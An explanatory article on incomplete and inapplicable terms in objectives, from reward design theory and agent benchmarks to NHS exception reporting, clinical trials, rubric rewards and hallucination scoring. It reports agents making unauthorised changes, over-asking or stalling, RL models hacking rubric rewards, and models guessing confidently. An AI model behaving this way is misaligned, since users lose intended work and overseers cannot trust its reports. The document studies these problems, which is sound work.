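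In the experiments on hidden rewards and time limits, per-step penalties gave agents a reason to end the episode sooner, and a per-step bonus gave one a reason to prolong it. In the nine-cell grid with the button, Parisi and colleagues tested an agent that estimated monitoring penalties separately from other rewards. The monitoring estimates favoured crossing the cells with negative rewards, because reaching the goal sooner would end the monitoring penalty of 0.2 per step. In the corridor with two coins, they point out that a penalty on every step gives an optimistic agent another reason to take the small coin, because that ends the episode sooner. With no discounting, one of Pardo and colleagues' hopping robots learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

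A designer can correct the zero by giving each kind of ending its own final reward. In the maze with −1 per step, a penalty of 20 for the pit would lower its total to −22 and make the exit the best choice. This works only for endings the designer has thought of. Any other ending still counts as zero, as does any outcome to which the reward function assigns no value.

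## Outcomes that a reward function does not mention

Many reward functions are weighted sums. The designer lists features of an outcome and gives each one a weight:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

A delivery robot might lose 1 point for each minute it takes and 5 for each dented parcel. If the reward function doesn't mention flower beds, driving over them doesn't change the total, just as if the designer had given them a weight of 0. But a designer who writes a 0 has decided that flower beds don't matter, while one who leaves them out has probably never considered them. Because the total is the same in both cases, the robot in effect applies a closed-world reading to the designer's wishes. The designer would have an opinion about flattened flowers if anyone asked, so the missing weight is an unknown value. The robot couldn't uncover it by turning on a monitor, as it could with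 a hidden reward.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about having to specify everything that stays the same as well as everything that changes. Designers remember to specify the task, but they easily forget the much longer list of things the robot should leave alone, because those things are already as people want them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel with people who draft contracts, whose terms also capture their goals imperfectly.

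### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She thinks of lawns and dirt paths but not lava. Her reward function therefore doesn't penalise lava, and when the robot later encounters some, it drives straight through.

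Alice's test ground had no lava, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same routes there as the one she wrote. The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the environment they have in mind. If w stands for the weights Alice intended and v for the weights she wrote, then:

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β × R)

Here R is the average reward, judged by w, of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

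P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) × P(w)

Suppose the intended weight for lava could be −10, 0 or 10. All three make Alice's written reward equally likely, so the robot keeps its initial beliefs about lava. But it can be fairly sure that Alice dislikes grass, because a reward that kept the robot off grass would have been a poor choice if she liked it. The calculation therefore lets the robot distinguish what Alice considered from what she did not, which it could not do from the written weights alone.

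Uncertainty protects the robot only if it affects the choice of route. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of lava, while a detour takes 8.

| Intended weight for lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 16 | 2 |

If the three weights are equally likely, the short route averages 6 and the detour 2, so a robot that maximised its average reward would still drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample plausible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

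The experiments tested this by measuring how often the robot entered lava on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava with an arbitrary weight. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and no terrain label. Alice's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fitted it directly to the numbers or applied it to the output of a classifier, a program that labelled each cell as one of those three terrains.

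The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method. The classifier had no label for unfamiliar terrain, so it gave each lava cell one of its three labels, and cells labelled "target" attracted the robot. The robot could not tell that these labels were placeholders for unknown terrain.

The experiments used simulated designers whose only mistake was to forget lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called for studies with people, who may make other mistakes. Their method works only if one of the reward functions the robot considers is close to the intended one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the inference and cautious planning, and also has the robot ask the designer questions. The original method is now mainly of historical interest, because many agents receive their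 tasks as text instead of hand-written weights.

### A theorem about incomplete rewards

The lava does harm only if it lies on the robot's route. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete reward is bound to do harm in the end. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each.
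- The attributes compete for limited resources, so there is a limit on how much of everything the world can contain.
- The reward function rises with every attribute it lists but leaves out at least one.
- The robot keeps going until the reward is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. While an unlisted attribute is above that minimum, the robot can lower it and use the freed resources to raise a listed one.

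This might not matter if the lowest value were tolerable. Their main theorem covers the case where it isn't. Let U be how good people find a state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources permit it. The theorem requires the following set to be compact (closed and bounded) for every number u:

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

The first condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds and an unlisted attribute can fall low enough, maximising any incomplete reward eventually drives U down to u or below. Without the first condition, the robot can maximise some incomplete reward without such a loss.

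Suppose a warehouse has 64 staff hours a week to divide between packing and maintenance. The owner values each at the base-2 logarithm of its hours, so doubling the hours for either one adds a point. The reward function mentions only packing.

| Packing hours | Maintenance hours | Reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 4.00 | 9.58 |
| 32 | 32 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 48 | 16 | 5.58 | 9.58 |
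| 60 | 4 | 5.91 | 7.91 |
| 63 | 1 | 5.98 | 5.98 |

The owner gains at first because packing was short of staff. After the midpoint, the reward keeps rising but the value to the owner falls. Each further halving of maintenance lowers that value by one point and adds almost nothing to packing, so the loss has no limit. A law requiring 4 hours of maintenance would keep the value from falling below 7.91, which is why the theorem needs an attribute that can fall low enough.

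The theorem concerns only where optimisation ends, and an owner who stopped the robot at 32 hours would be better off. The theorem also depends on packing and maintenance sharing a budget. If they had separate staff, the robot would gain nothing by cutting maintenance.

Adding more terms to the reward has its own risks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the designer mistakenly rewards an intermediate step towards the goal with a twentieth of the goal's reward. After reaching the goal, an agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The agent therefore collects more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step, so it never goes on to the goal.

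### Preferences inferred from the state of a room

Shah and colleagues looked for evidence of unstated preferences in the state of a robot's surroundings when it starts work. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she probably took care not to break it.

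For each possible reward function, the program adds up the probabilities of all the things Alice might have done before the robot arrived that would leave the room as the robot finds it. It then picks the reward function that makes this state most likely. If someone who did not care about the vase would break it on half of all trips across the room, it would survive ten trips only about 0.1% of the time, but it would always survive if that person avoided it on every trip. The robot adds the inferred reward to the written one, with a factor that sets the balance between them.

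The paper compares this with two simpler remedies. One penalises any change to the room's features. The other penalises the robot for making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted.

| Situation | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
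| Vase in the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to collect | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train that needs a battery | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot with the penalty for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. Both penalties kept the robot from using up a battery to run the train. The inference method, given a missing battery and a working train, attributed to Alice both a desire for the train to run and a dislike of batteries, because either could explain her behaviour based on the state of the room.

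The last row shows the method's main weakness. Alice's route never went near the second vase, so it would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and it did not break the vase. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so a robot using this method would not infer that preference.

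The robot also needed a correct model of how its world worked and a list of features that already included broken vases, because the method could infer a feature's weight but could not add a missing feature. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written list with learned features, and simulated robots learned a particular skill from a single state. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as one of many kinds of choice that reveal preferences. For example, a clean carpet suggests that people have chosen to walk around it.

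### Goals whose terms stop referring to anything

A robot told to protect a vase needs a model of the world that contains vases. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers what happens when an agent adopts a better model that lacks the things its goal refers to. The paper calls an agent's model its *ontology* and the resulting problem an *ontological crisis*.

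In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with a quantum model that may not contain atoms. The goal's value in the new model is inapplicable, rather than merely unknown, until someone reinterprets the goal, because no measurement of atoms could supply it. Setting the value to 0 would make the agent indifferent to temperature, though its programmers still want the region kept at that temperature.

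De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and use the old values. If φ(o | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state o, the value of s is:

new value of s = sum over all o of φ(o | s) × old value of o

To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the opposite direction. It adjusts both translations until the two models, compared through them, predict nearly the same movements and observations.

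De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's old model of the corridor has four positions, and its new model has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, and the new second and fourth positions with the old second and third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

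The test was easy because the agent could see when it was at either end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. It also translates every new state into some mixture of old ones, so it gives every goal a counterpart in the new model, even when none exists. For example, chemists once believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. An agent built to conserve phlogiston should conclude that there is none to conserve, but this method would have it conserve the nearest substitute.

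An alternative is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since these signals keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the outside world, and the agent might manipulate the signals instead.

### Whether caution paralyses an agent

Almost any action changes something that the instructions leave out. A robot that assumed all such changes were as harmful as possible might never move. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this. In their model, a robot could in principle gain a tiny amount of a listed attribute by destroying a huge amount of an unlisted one. An owner who knows nothing else about the robot and wants the best guaranteed outcome should switch it off immediately.

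Inverse reward design has a milder form of the problem. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. How cautious the robot is depends partly on where the zero point of the reward is set. If staying put scores 0 under every possible set of weights, the robot moves only when moving scores above 0 under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by setting the zero point at the robot's typical behaviour in training, so that it could default to that behaviour instead of standing still. They think this worked because the test maps resembled the training map.

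Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reply that the worst case is too pessimistic if the robot doesn't waste resources. In that case, every hour the warehouse robot takes from maintenance goes to packing. The owner can list whichever attribute is currently worth most per hour, let the robot make a small change, and check again. If packing starts at 16 hours, this helps until it reaches 32 hours, where the owner should stop. The method works only if the robot changes things slowly enough for the owner to keep up and doesn't prevent changes to the reward.

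Another response is to forbid changes to anything unlisted. Any increase in the reward is then a real gain, but the robot must know everything it is affecting, including things nobody thought to list. This rule can also bring back the paralysis. Every hour in the warehouse is already in use, so the robot could not improve packing without taking time from maintenance.

### Unstated requirements in tests of language-model agents

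Language models are trained on human writing, so they can infer some of what people want that a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often met requirements the prompt omitted, but inconsistently. After a model update, performance was more likely to get worse on these requirements than on stated ones. Writing every requirement into one prompt also hurt performance, because the models did not reliably follow long lists of instructions.

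Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements that the models could discover by exploring the environment. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space presumably does not include active projects or files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. This rate is a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed.

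Comparing the same task with and without a stated restriction shows its effect more clearly. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 48 computer tasks, using five models and four *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

| | Restrictions stated | Restrictions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Obeyed the restrictions | 98.7% | 4.7% |

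A score based only on completion would show almost no difference. Some of the drop in obedience is unavoidable, since the agents could not see the rules and a sensible person might have broken some of them too. But the agents rarely asked, and Huang and colleagues estimated that obedience would have risen only to 9.4% if every agent that asked had received full information.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a run in which an agent completes a harmless request and causes unintended damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised changes, a broader category, in 201 office tasks with 11 models. Such changes occurred in 12.8% of successful runs overall, and in 4.1% when deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting, were excluded. In one case, a user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four models also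 added a comment to a linked support ticket.

The amount of damage an agent could do seems to have little effect on whether it acts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 69 maintenance tasks, each worded in 32 ways. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared systems. When they acted, 67.9% of runs were correct and within bounds if the instructions identified the target exactly, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions. The agents asked more questions when the target was vague, probably because "which branch do you mean?" is an obvious question to ask. There is no equally obvious question when the potential for damage is large. The agents used fairly small models with confirmation turned off, so the rates may be lower for stronger models or under supervision.

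*Task Success Is Not Enough* also measured the downsides of caution. On 115 of its riskier tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing anything the user had not named. The instruction cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52–71% but lowered task completion by 13–17 percentage points. The real drop in completion is probably smaller, because nobody answered the agents' questions, so a task that needed only a quick "yes" counted as a failure. Without the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes of the 11 models, but it also stopped to ask unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks.

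## Leaving inapplicable cases out of a score

A scoring rule can also go wrong when an item it lists doesn't apply to the case. Suppose an inspector scores restaurants on ten items, including whether the car park is well lit and whether bar staff check customers' ages. One restaurant has no car park or bar and meets six of the other eight items. The inspector can count the two inapplicable items as failed, count them as met, or leave them out and score the restaurant out of eight.

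| Inapplicable items | Calculation | Score | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failed | 6/10 | 60% | 0% and 80% |
| Count as met | 8/10 | 80% | 20% and 100% |
| Dropped | 6/8 | 75% | 0% and 100% |

If no restaurant in town had a car park or a bar, the choice of rule would not affect their ranking, because every rule gives a higher score for meeting more of the other eight items. The choice matters when the number of applicable items varies. Suppose a second restaurant has both a car park and a bar and meets seven of the ten items, scoring 70%. It beats the first restaurant if inapplicable items count as failed, but loses under either of the other rules. Counting inapplicable items as failed also gives the first owner a reason to open a bar just to raise the restaurant's score.

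Dropping inapplicable items is usually the best choice for an average, as with the accountants' commissions. But it makes each remaining item worth 12.5 points instead of 10, and if no items apply, the score is 0/0. It also gives the owner a reason to argue that a failed item doesn't apply. If the inspector agreed to drop one of the two failed items, the score would rise from 75% to 6/7, or 86%. If inapplicable items counted as met, the same change would raise the score from 80% to 90%. The owner would gain nothing from relabelling a failed item only if inapplicable items counted as failed.

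### Exception reporting in British general practice

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, a payment scheme that the United Kingdom's National Health Service introduced in 2004, let doctors drop patients from the denominator of their scores. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma describe its rules in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (2008). The scheme paid general practices, the clinics where family doctors work, about £1 billion a year for their results on 146 indicators. An average practice with four doctors could earn about £130,000.

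For 65 of the indicators, payment depended on the share of patients with a condition for whom the practice had met a target. One target, for example, was a blood pressure of 150/90 or less in patients with heart disease. The formula was:

achievement = N / (P − E)

N is the number of patients for whom the practice met the target, P is the number it had recorded as having the condition, and E is the number it had excluded as unsuitable. Doctors called these exclusions *exception reporting*. Payment started at 25% achievement and rose in a straight line to an upper threshold of 50% to 90%, depending on the indicator, after which it stayed the same.

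Suppose a practice has 100 patients with a condition and has treated 70 of them, so its achievement is 70%. If it excludes 20 of the 30 untreated patients, its achievement becomes 70/80, or 87.5%. With an upper threshold of 90%, its share of the available payment rises from 69% to 96%. To get the same result without excluding anyone, the practice would have to treat 18 more patients.

The rule had a good purpose, because without exclusions a doctor would lose money by not prescribing a drug to a patient who was allergic to it. Earlier schemes for cervical screening and childhood vaccination had no exclusions, so a doctor could shrink the denominator only by removing patients from the practice's list. Gravelle and colleagues report that doctors knew about this incentive but that there were few documented cases of anyone acting on it.

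Only some of the nine grounds for exclusion made a target inapplicable. An allergy to a drug makes a prescribing target inapplicable, and *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* gives the example of a mastectomy, which does the same for a mammography target. But a practice could also exclude patients who had ignored three invitations in a year. These patients have a blood pressure that the practice has not measured, so the missing value is unknown rather than inapplicable. Doctors interviewed for *Reasons for exception reporting* defended such exclusions. One explained that you can't tell patients with serious mental illness to "come back next week". That is a reason not to penalise the doctor, but the patient's blood pressure is still just as important.

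The scheme also allowed for unsuitable patients twice. It set the upper thresholds below 100% partly to protect patients whom the treatment might harm, and then let doctors exclude the same patients. A practice that excludes 20 of its 100 patients needs to treat only 56 to reach a threshold of 70%. *Mind the gap* (2008) argued that once doctors had excluded the unsuitable patients, there was no reason to keep any upper threshold below 100%.

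### How much exception reporting was gaming

Doran et al. found that the median English practice excluded 6% of its patients in the scheme's first year, and only 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. The exclusion rate was the strongest predictor of a practice's reported achievement. This is weak evidence of gaming, because excluding untreated patients raises reported achievement whether or not the reasons for excluding them are honest.

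A second study by Tim Doran and colleagues, published in 2008, found a median of 5.3%. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008), they concluded that exclusions improved the scheme and that gaming was rare. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, examined 8,331 practices for 2006–07 and found an average rate of 7.4% for three groups of diseases, but 168 practices had at least double that rate.

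The pattern of exclusions makes medical sense. In Scotland, practices excluded 27.6% of heart patients from the target for prescribing beta blockers, which many people cannot take. They excluded only 0.7% of patients with high blood pressure from the target for advice on quitting smoking, which is safe for everyone. If doctors had excluded patients only for money, the rates would probably not have differed so much.

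Gravelle and colleagues looked for gaming more directly, using two years of records from 916 Scottish practices. A practice could earn more by excluding patients from an indicator only if it was below that indicator's upper threshold. Exclusions help practices pass the threshold, so comparing practices within a single year would be misleading. Instead, the researchers grouped practices by whether they had passed the threshold in the first year and compared their exclusion rates in the second. They adjusted for patients' age, health, poverty and ethnicity, and for features of the practice.

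Practices had missed the threshold in about a quarter of the 56,980 combinations of practice and indicator. In those cases they then excluded 8.55% of patients, compared with a predicted 7.25% if they had passed. This suggests that the incentive accounted for about 15% of those exclusions, though the paper's abstract gives 10.9%. The effect was in the same direction for 60 of the 65 indicators. The gap shrank by about half when the researchers compared indicators within the same practice.

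Some of the remaining gap may come from valid exclusions, since a practice that had just lost money would have good reason to search its records for ones it had overlooked. But the test would miss a practice that passed the threshold by gaming in the first year and kept gaming in the second. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, but even the higher figure leaves about 85% of exclusions in the affected cases unexplained by the incentive.

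Doctors could also shrink the denominator by not recording that a patient had the condition. Practices that had passed more thresholds in the first year reported about 3.5% more patients with the conditions in the second, which could mean that practices that had passed fewer were recording too few. In the version published two years later, Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) again concluded that both kinds of record suggested gaming. But many doctors did more than the scheme paid for. Practices above the thresholds could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing any income.

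According to *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach*, concerns about gaming "have not been substantiated". That claim is too strong given the Scottish results, but nobody can settle the matter from totals alone. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that practices that left the scheme tended to have lower exclusion rates, but its data could not show whether the exclusions were clinically justified, which would require reading the patients' records.

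The exclusions had a modest cost. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* analysed records from 8,229 English practices for 2008–09 and estimated that exclusions added £30.8 million to payments, or 58p per patient. The median share of patients excluded because they had refused care was 0.44%.

A simple safeguard is to publish a second score that includes the excluded patients. For beta blockers, Scottish practices reported an average achievement of 75.6%, but only 54.7% of all their heart patients met the target. The first figure is a better measure of how well doctors followed the guidance, while the second shows how many patients were taking the drug.

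Excluded patients are also slightly more likely than other patients to be old, poor and ill with several conditions, and more likely to die within the next year, according to *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*. Doctors may have good reasons to exclude frail patients, but a score without them is a poor measure of care for the people who need it most.

### Outcomes after death in clinical trials

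Clinical trials face a similar problem when patients die before researchers can measure an outcome such as quality of life. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes an outcome that exists but that nobody recorded from one that death leaves undefined. Statisticians call the second case *truncation by death*. The international guideline *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, which the FDA issued in 2021, likewise reserves "missing data" for data that would have been meaningful but that nobody collected, which excludes measurements after a patient's death because they do not exist.

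Leaving patients who have died out of an average quality-of-life score can make a life-saving treatment look harmful. Suppose a trial has two groups of 100 patients. In each group, 80 robust patients score 70 out of 100, and 20 frail patients score 30 for as long as they live. Without the treatment, all the frail patients die before the final measurement. The treatment keeps them alive and has no other effect.

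| Method | Untreated | Treated | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the survivors | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Score death as 0 | 56 | 62 | +6 |
| Use the last score before death | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Estimate the score had the patient lived | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Compare only patients who would survive either way | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Although the treatment harmed nobody, the survivors' average falls by 8 points because the treated group's includes 20 frail people whose counterparts in the other group are dead. Under the guideline, using only the survivors' average is inappropriate when a treatment saves lives. Leaving people out was harmless with the accountants' commissions because a commission has no effect on who is an accountant, but here the treatment affects who is left out.

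Scoring death as 0 keeps everyone in the comparison, but it mixes the effect on survival with the effect on quality of life, as *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) points out. The result also depends on the score chosen for death. A score of 30 would erase the benefit, and a higher score would make the treatment look harmful again.

The other three methods show that the treatment did not improve anyone's quality of life while they were alive, but they omit the 20 lives it saved, so researchers need to report survival separately. Each also has its own difficulty. Estimating how the dead would have scored requires assumptions about a world in which they lived. The last score before death may come from a much earlier date than the survivors' scores. Nobody can identify the patients who would survive under either treatment, because each patient receives only one. All 100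 patients in the treated group are alive, so researchers would have to estimate from signs such as frailty which 20 would otherwise have died.

Leaving inapplicable cases out of a score can even make death look like a good outcome. *The estimands framework* gives the example of a COVID-19 trial that counts days on a ventilator, where fewer days is better. A patient who dies on day 3 has at most 3 such days, while one who recovers after 15 days has 15. Counting days alive without a ventilator over 28 days reverses the order, because the patient who recovers has 13 and the one who dies has at most 3.

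The guideline leaves the choice of method to the researchers but recommends that they define what they are estimating before the trial starts. Doctors using exception reporting, by contrast, could see which patients had missed a target before deciding whom to exclude. Deciding in advance prevents researchers from picking the method with the best result, but statisticians still disagreed over whether some outcomes did not exist or were merely missing. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025) therefore asked for clarification of "existence of the measurements".

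### Inapplicable criteria in rubric rewards

Developers now train language models with *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria against which a second language model, the judge, checks each answer. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used prompt-specific rubrics as a reward for reinforcement learning. Someone writing a rubric for a single prompt can leave out criteria that don't apply, but can still include some by mistake. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists among the common flaws criteria that assume a context absent from the prompt, such as a particular legal jurisdiction.

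If an inapplicable criterion gets through, the judge usually has no way to mark it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, the judge must return true or false for every criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula, in which some criteria describe desirable content and others describe pitfalls:

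reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of pitfalls avoided) / total weight

This formula counts an inapplicable criterion as failed or as met depending on its wording. Suppose an adult asks about a headache, and the rubric includes a criterion about children's doses. A sensible answer fails the criterion if it is "gives the correct dose for a child", but gets full credit for it if it is the pitfall "gives the wrong dose for a child". With ten equally weighted criteria, two of them inapplicable, an answer that meets six of the other eight would score 60% under the first wording and 80% under the second.

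*Pitfalls* create a further problem because an answer can avoid them by leaving things out. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, checks for prohibitions that a response would pass by saying nothing, and keeps them only where needed, such as for safety. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives credit for each avoided pitfall and tells the judge to grade refusals like any other text. *RuACT* (2026) counts every criterion as failed if there is no usable final answer, including those that require the answer to avoid something.

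An inapplicable criterion does no harm in training if every answer gets the same mark on it. Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. A criterion that every answer meets or every answer fails doesn't change which answers are above average. But if the inapplicable criterion is "gives the correct dose for a child", an answer that adds this irrelevant dose gets a higher reward than one that leaves it out.

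Conditional criteria are harder to handle because the model's answer determines whether they apply. Suppose one of ten equally weighted criteria is "if the answer recommends a drug, it gives the correct dose". The answer meets six of the other nine criteria whether or not it recommends a drug, and p is the probability that the model gets the dose right. Recommending a drug then gives an average score of (6 + p)/10.

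| If the answer recommends no drug, the criterion | Score without a drug | Recommending a drug scores better |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failed | 60% | If p is above 0 |
| Counts as met | 70% | Never |
| Is dropped | 67% | If p is above 67% |

The first rule favours recommending a drug even if the dose is a guess. The second favours recommending none unless the model is certain to get the dose right, in which case the scores are equal. If the criterion is dropped, the cut-off of 67% is just the answer's score on the other nine criteria, so an answer that met all nine could never raise its score by recommending a drug. None of the rules takes account of whether the patient needs a drug, so the rubric needs a separate criterion for that.

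The method in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) could avoid this problem. It marks each score as valid or invalid and averages only the valid scores for each criterion. The adjustment for a valid score measures how far it is above or below that average. Invalid scores get an adjustment of 0, so they push training in neither direction. The weights of the other criteria stay the same, whereas dropping an item from a denominator increases them. If the judge marked the dose criterion as invalid for answers without a drug, that criterion would neither help nor hurt those answers.

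Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical questions and compared its answers with those of the original model. Three stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while relevance fell by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The study did not measure whether models exploit inapplicable criteria, but these results show a related problem.

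About 90% of the weight in the rubrics the researchers analysed was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. This fits the idea that training encouraged the model to add material that did not apply, but the evidence is only a correlation. The model could also have written too much about things that did apply, and the researchers did not distinguish between the two.

Someone also has to decide which criteria apply. *PReMISE* (2026) uses a separate judge, which decides from the prompt whether a response could succeed or fail on a criterion. The model therefore cannot avoid a criterion by changing its answer, as a doctor could improve a score by excluding a patient. This works for the criterion about the child's dose, but not for the conditional criterion about drugs, because the judge has to read the answer to know whether that criterion applies.

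A judge that reads the answer can make mistakes that training then reinforces. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model using a weak judge and had three stronger models check the medical criteria that the judge newly credited. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. They measured errors about whether answers met the criteria, but a model could probably also learn to exploit errors about whether the criteria applied.

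## Scoring "I don't know" in language models

A language model that lacks a fact can either guess or *abstain*, which means declining to give a value, such as by answering "I don't know". Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0.

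Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, the first model abstains and the second guesses, getting 4 right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for errors, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading helps keep *hallucinations* (plausible but false statements) in language models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, including 1 January. Like the clerk's 1900-01-01, each was a valid date in the requested format.

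Developers first train a language model to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues proved, under simplified assumptions, that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

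Developers then train the model further, partly to remove these errors, but they compare versions by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a reply with factual errors could score a 5 or 6. The survey shows that the incentive to guess is widespread, but it doesn't measure how many hallucinations that incentive causes.

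The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranking by right answers puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. It doesn't seem to know more, because when both models were prompted to always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

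### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explains the scoring: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering beats abstaining if its average score is above 0:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the break-even point is the stated threshold t.

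With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

| Probability of being right | Average score for answering |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would move the break-even point to 67%. The journal version has the correct figure. It also gives an equivalent rule that may be easier to follow, with 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At t = 0, both rules become ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

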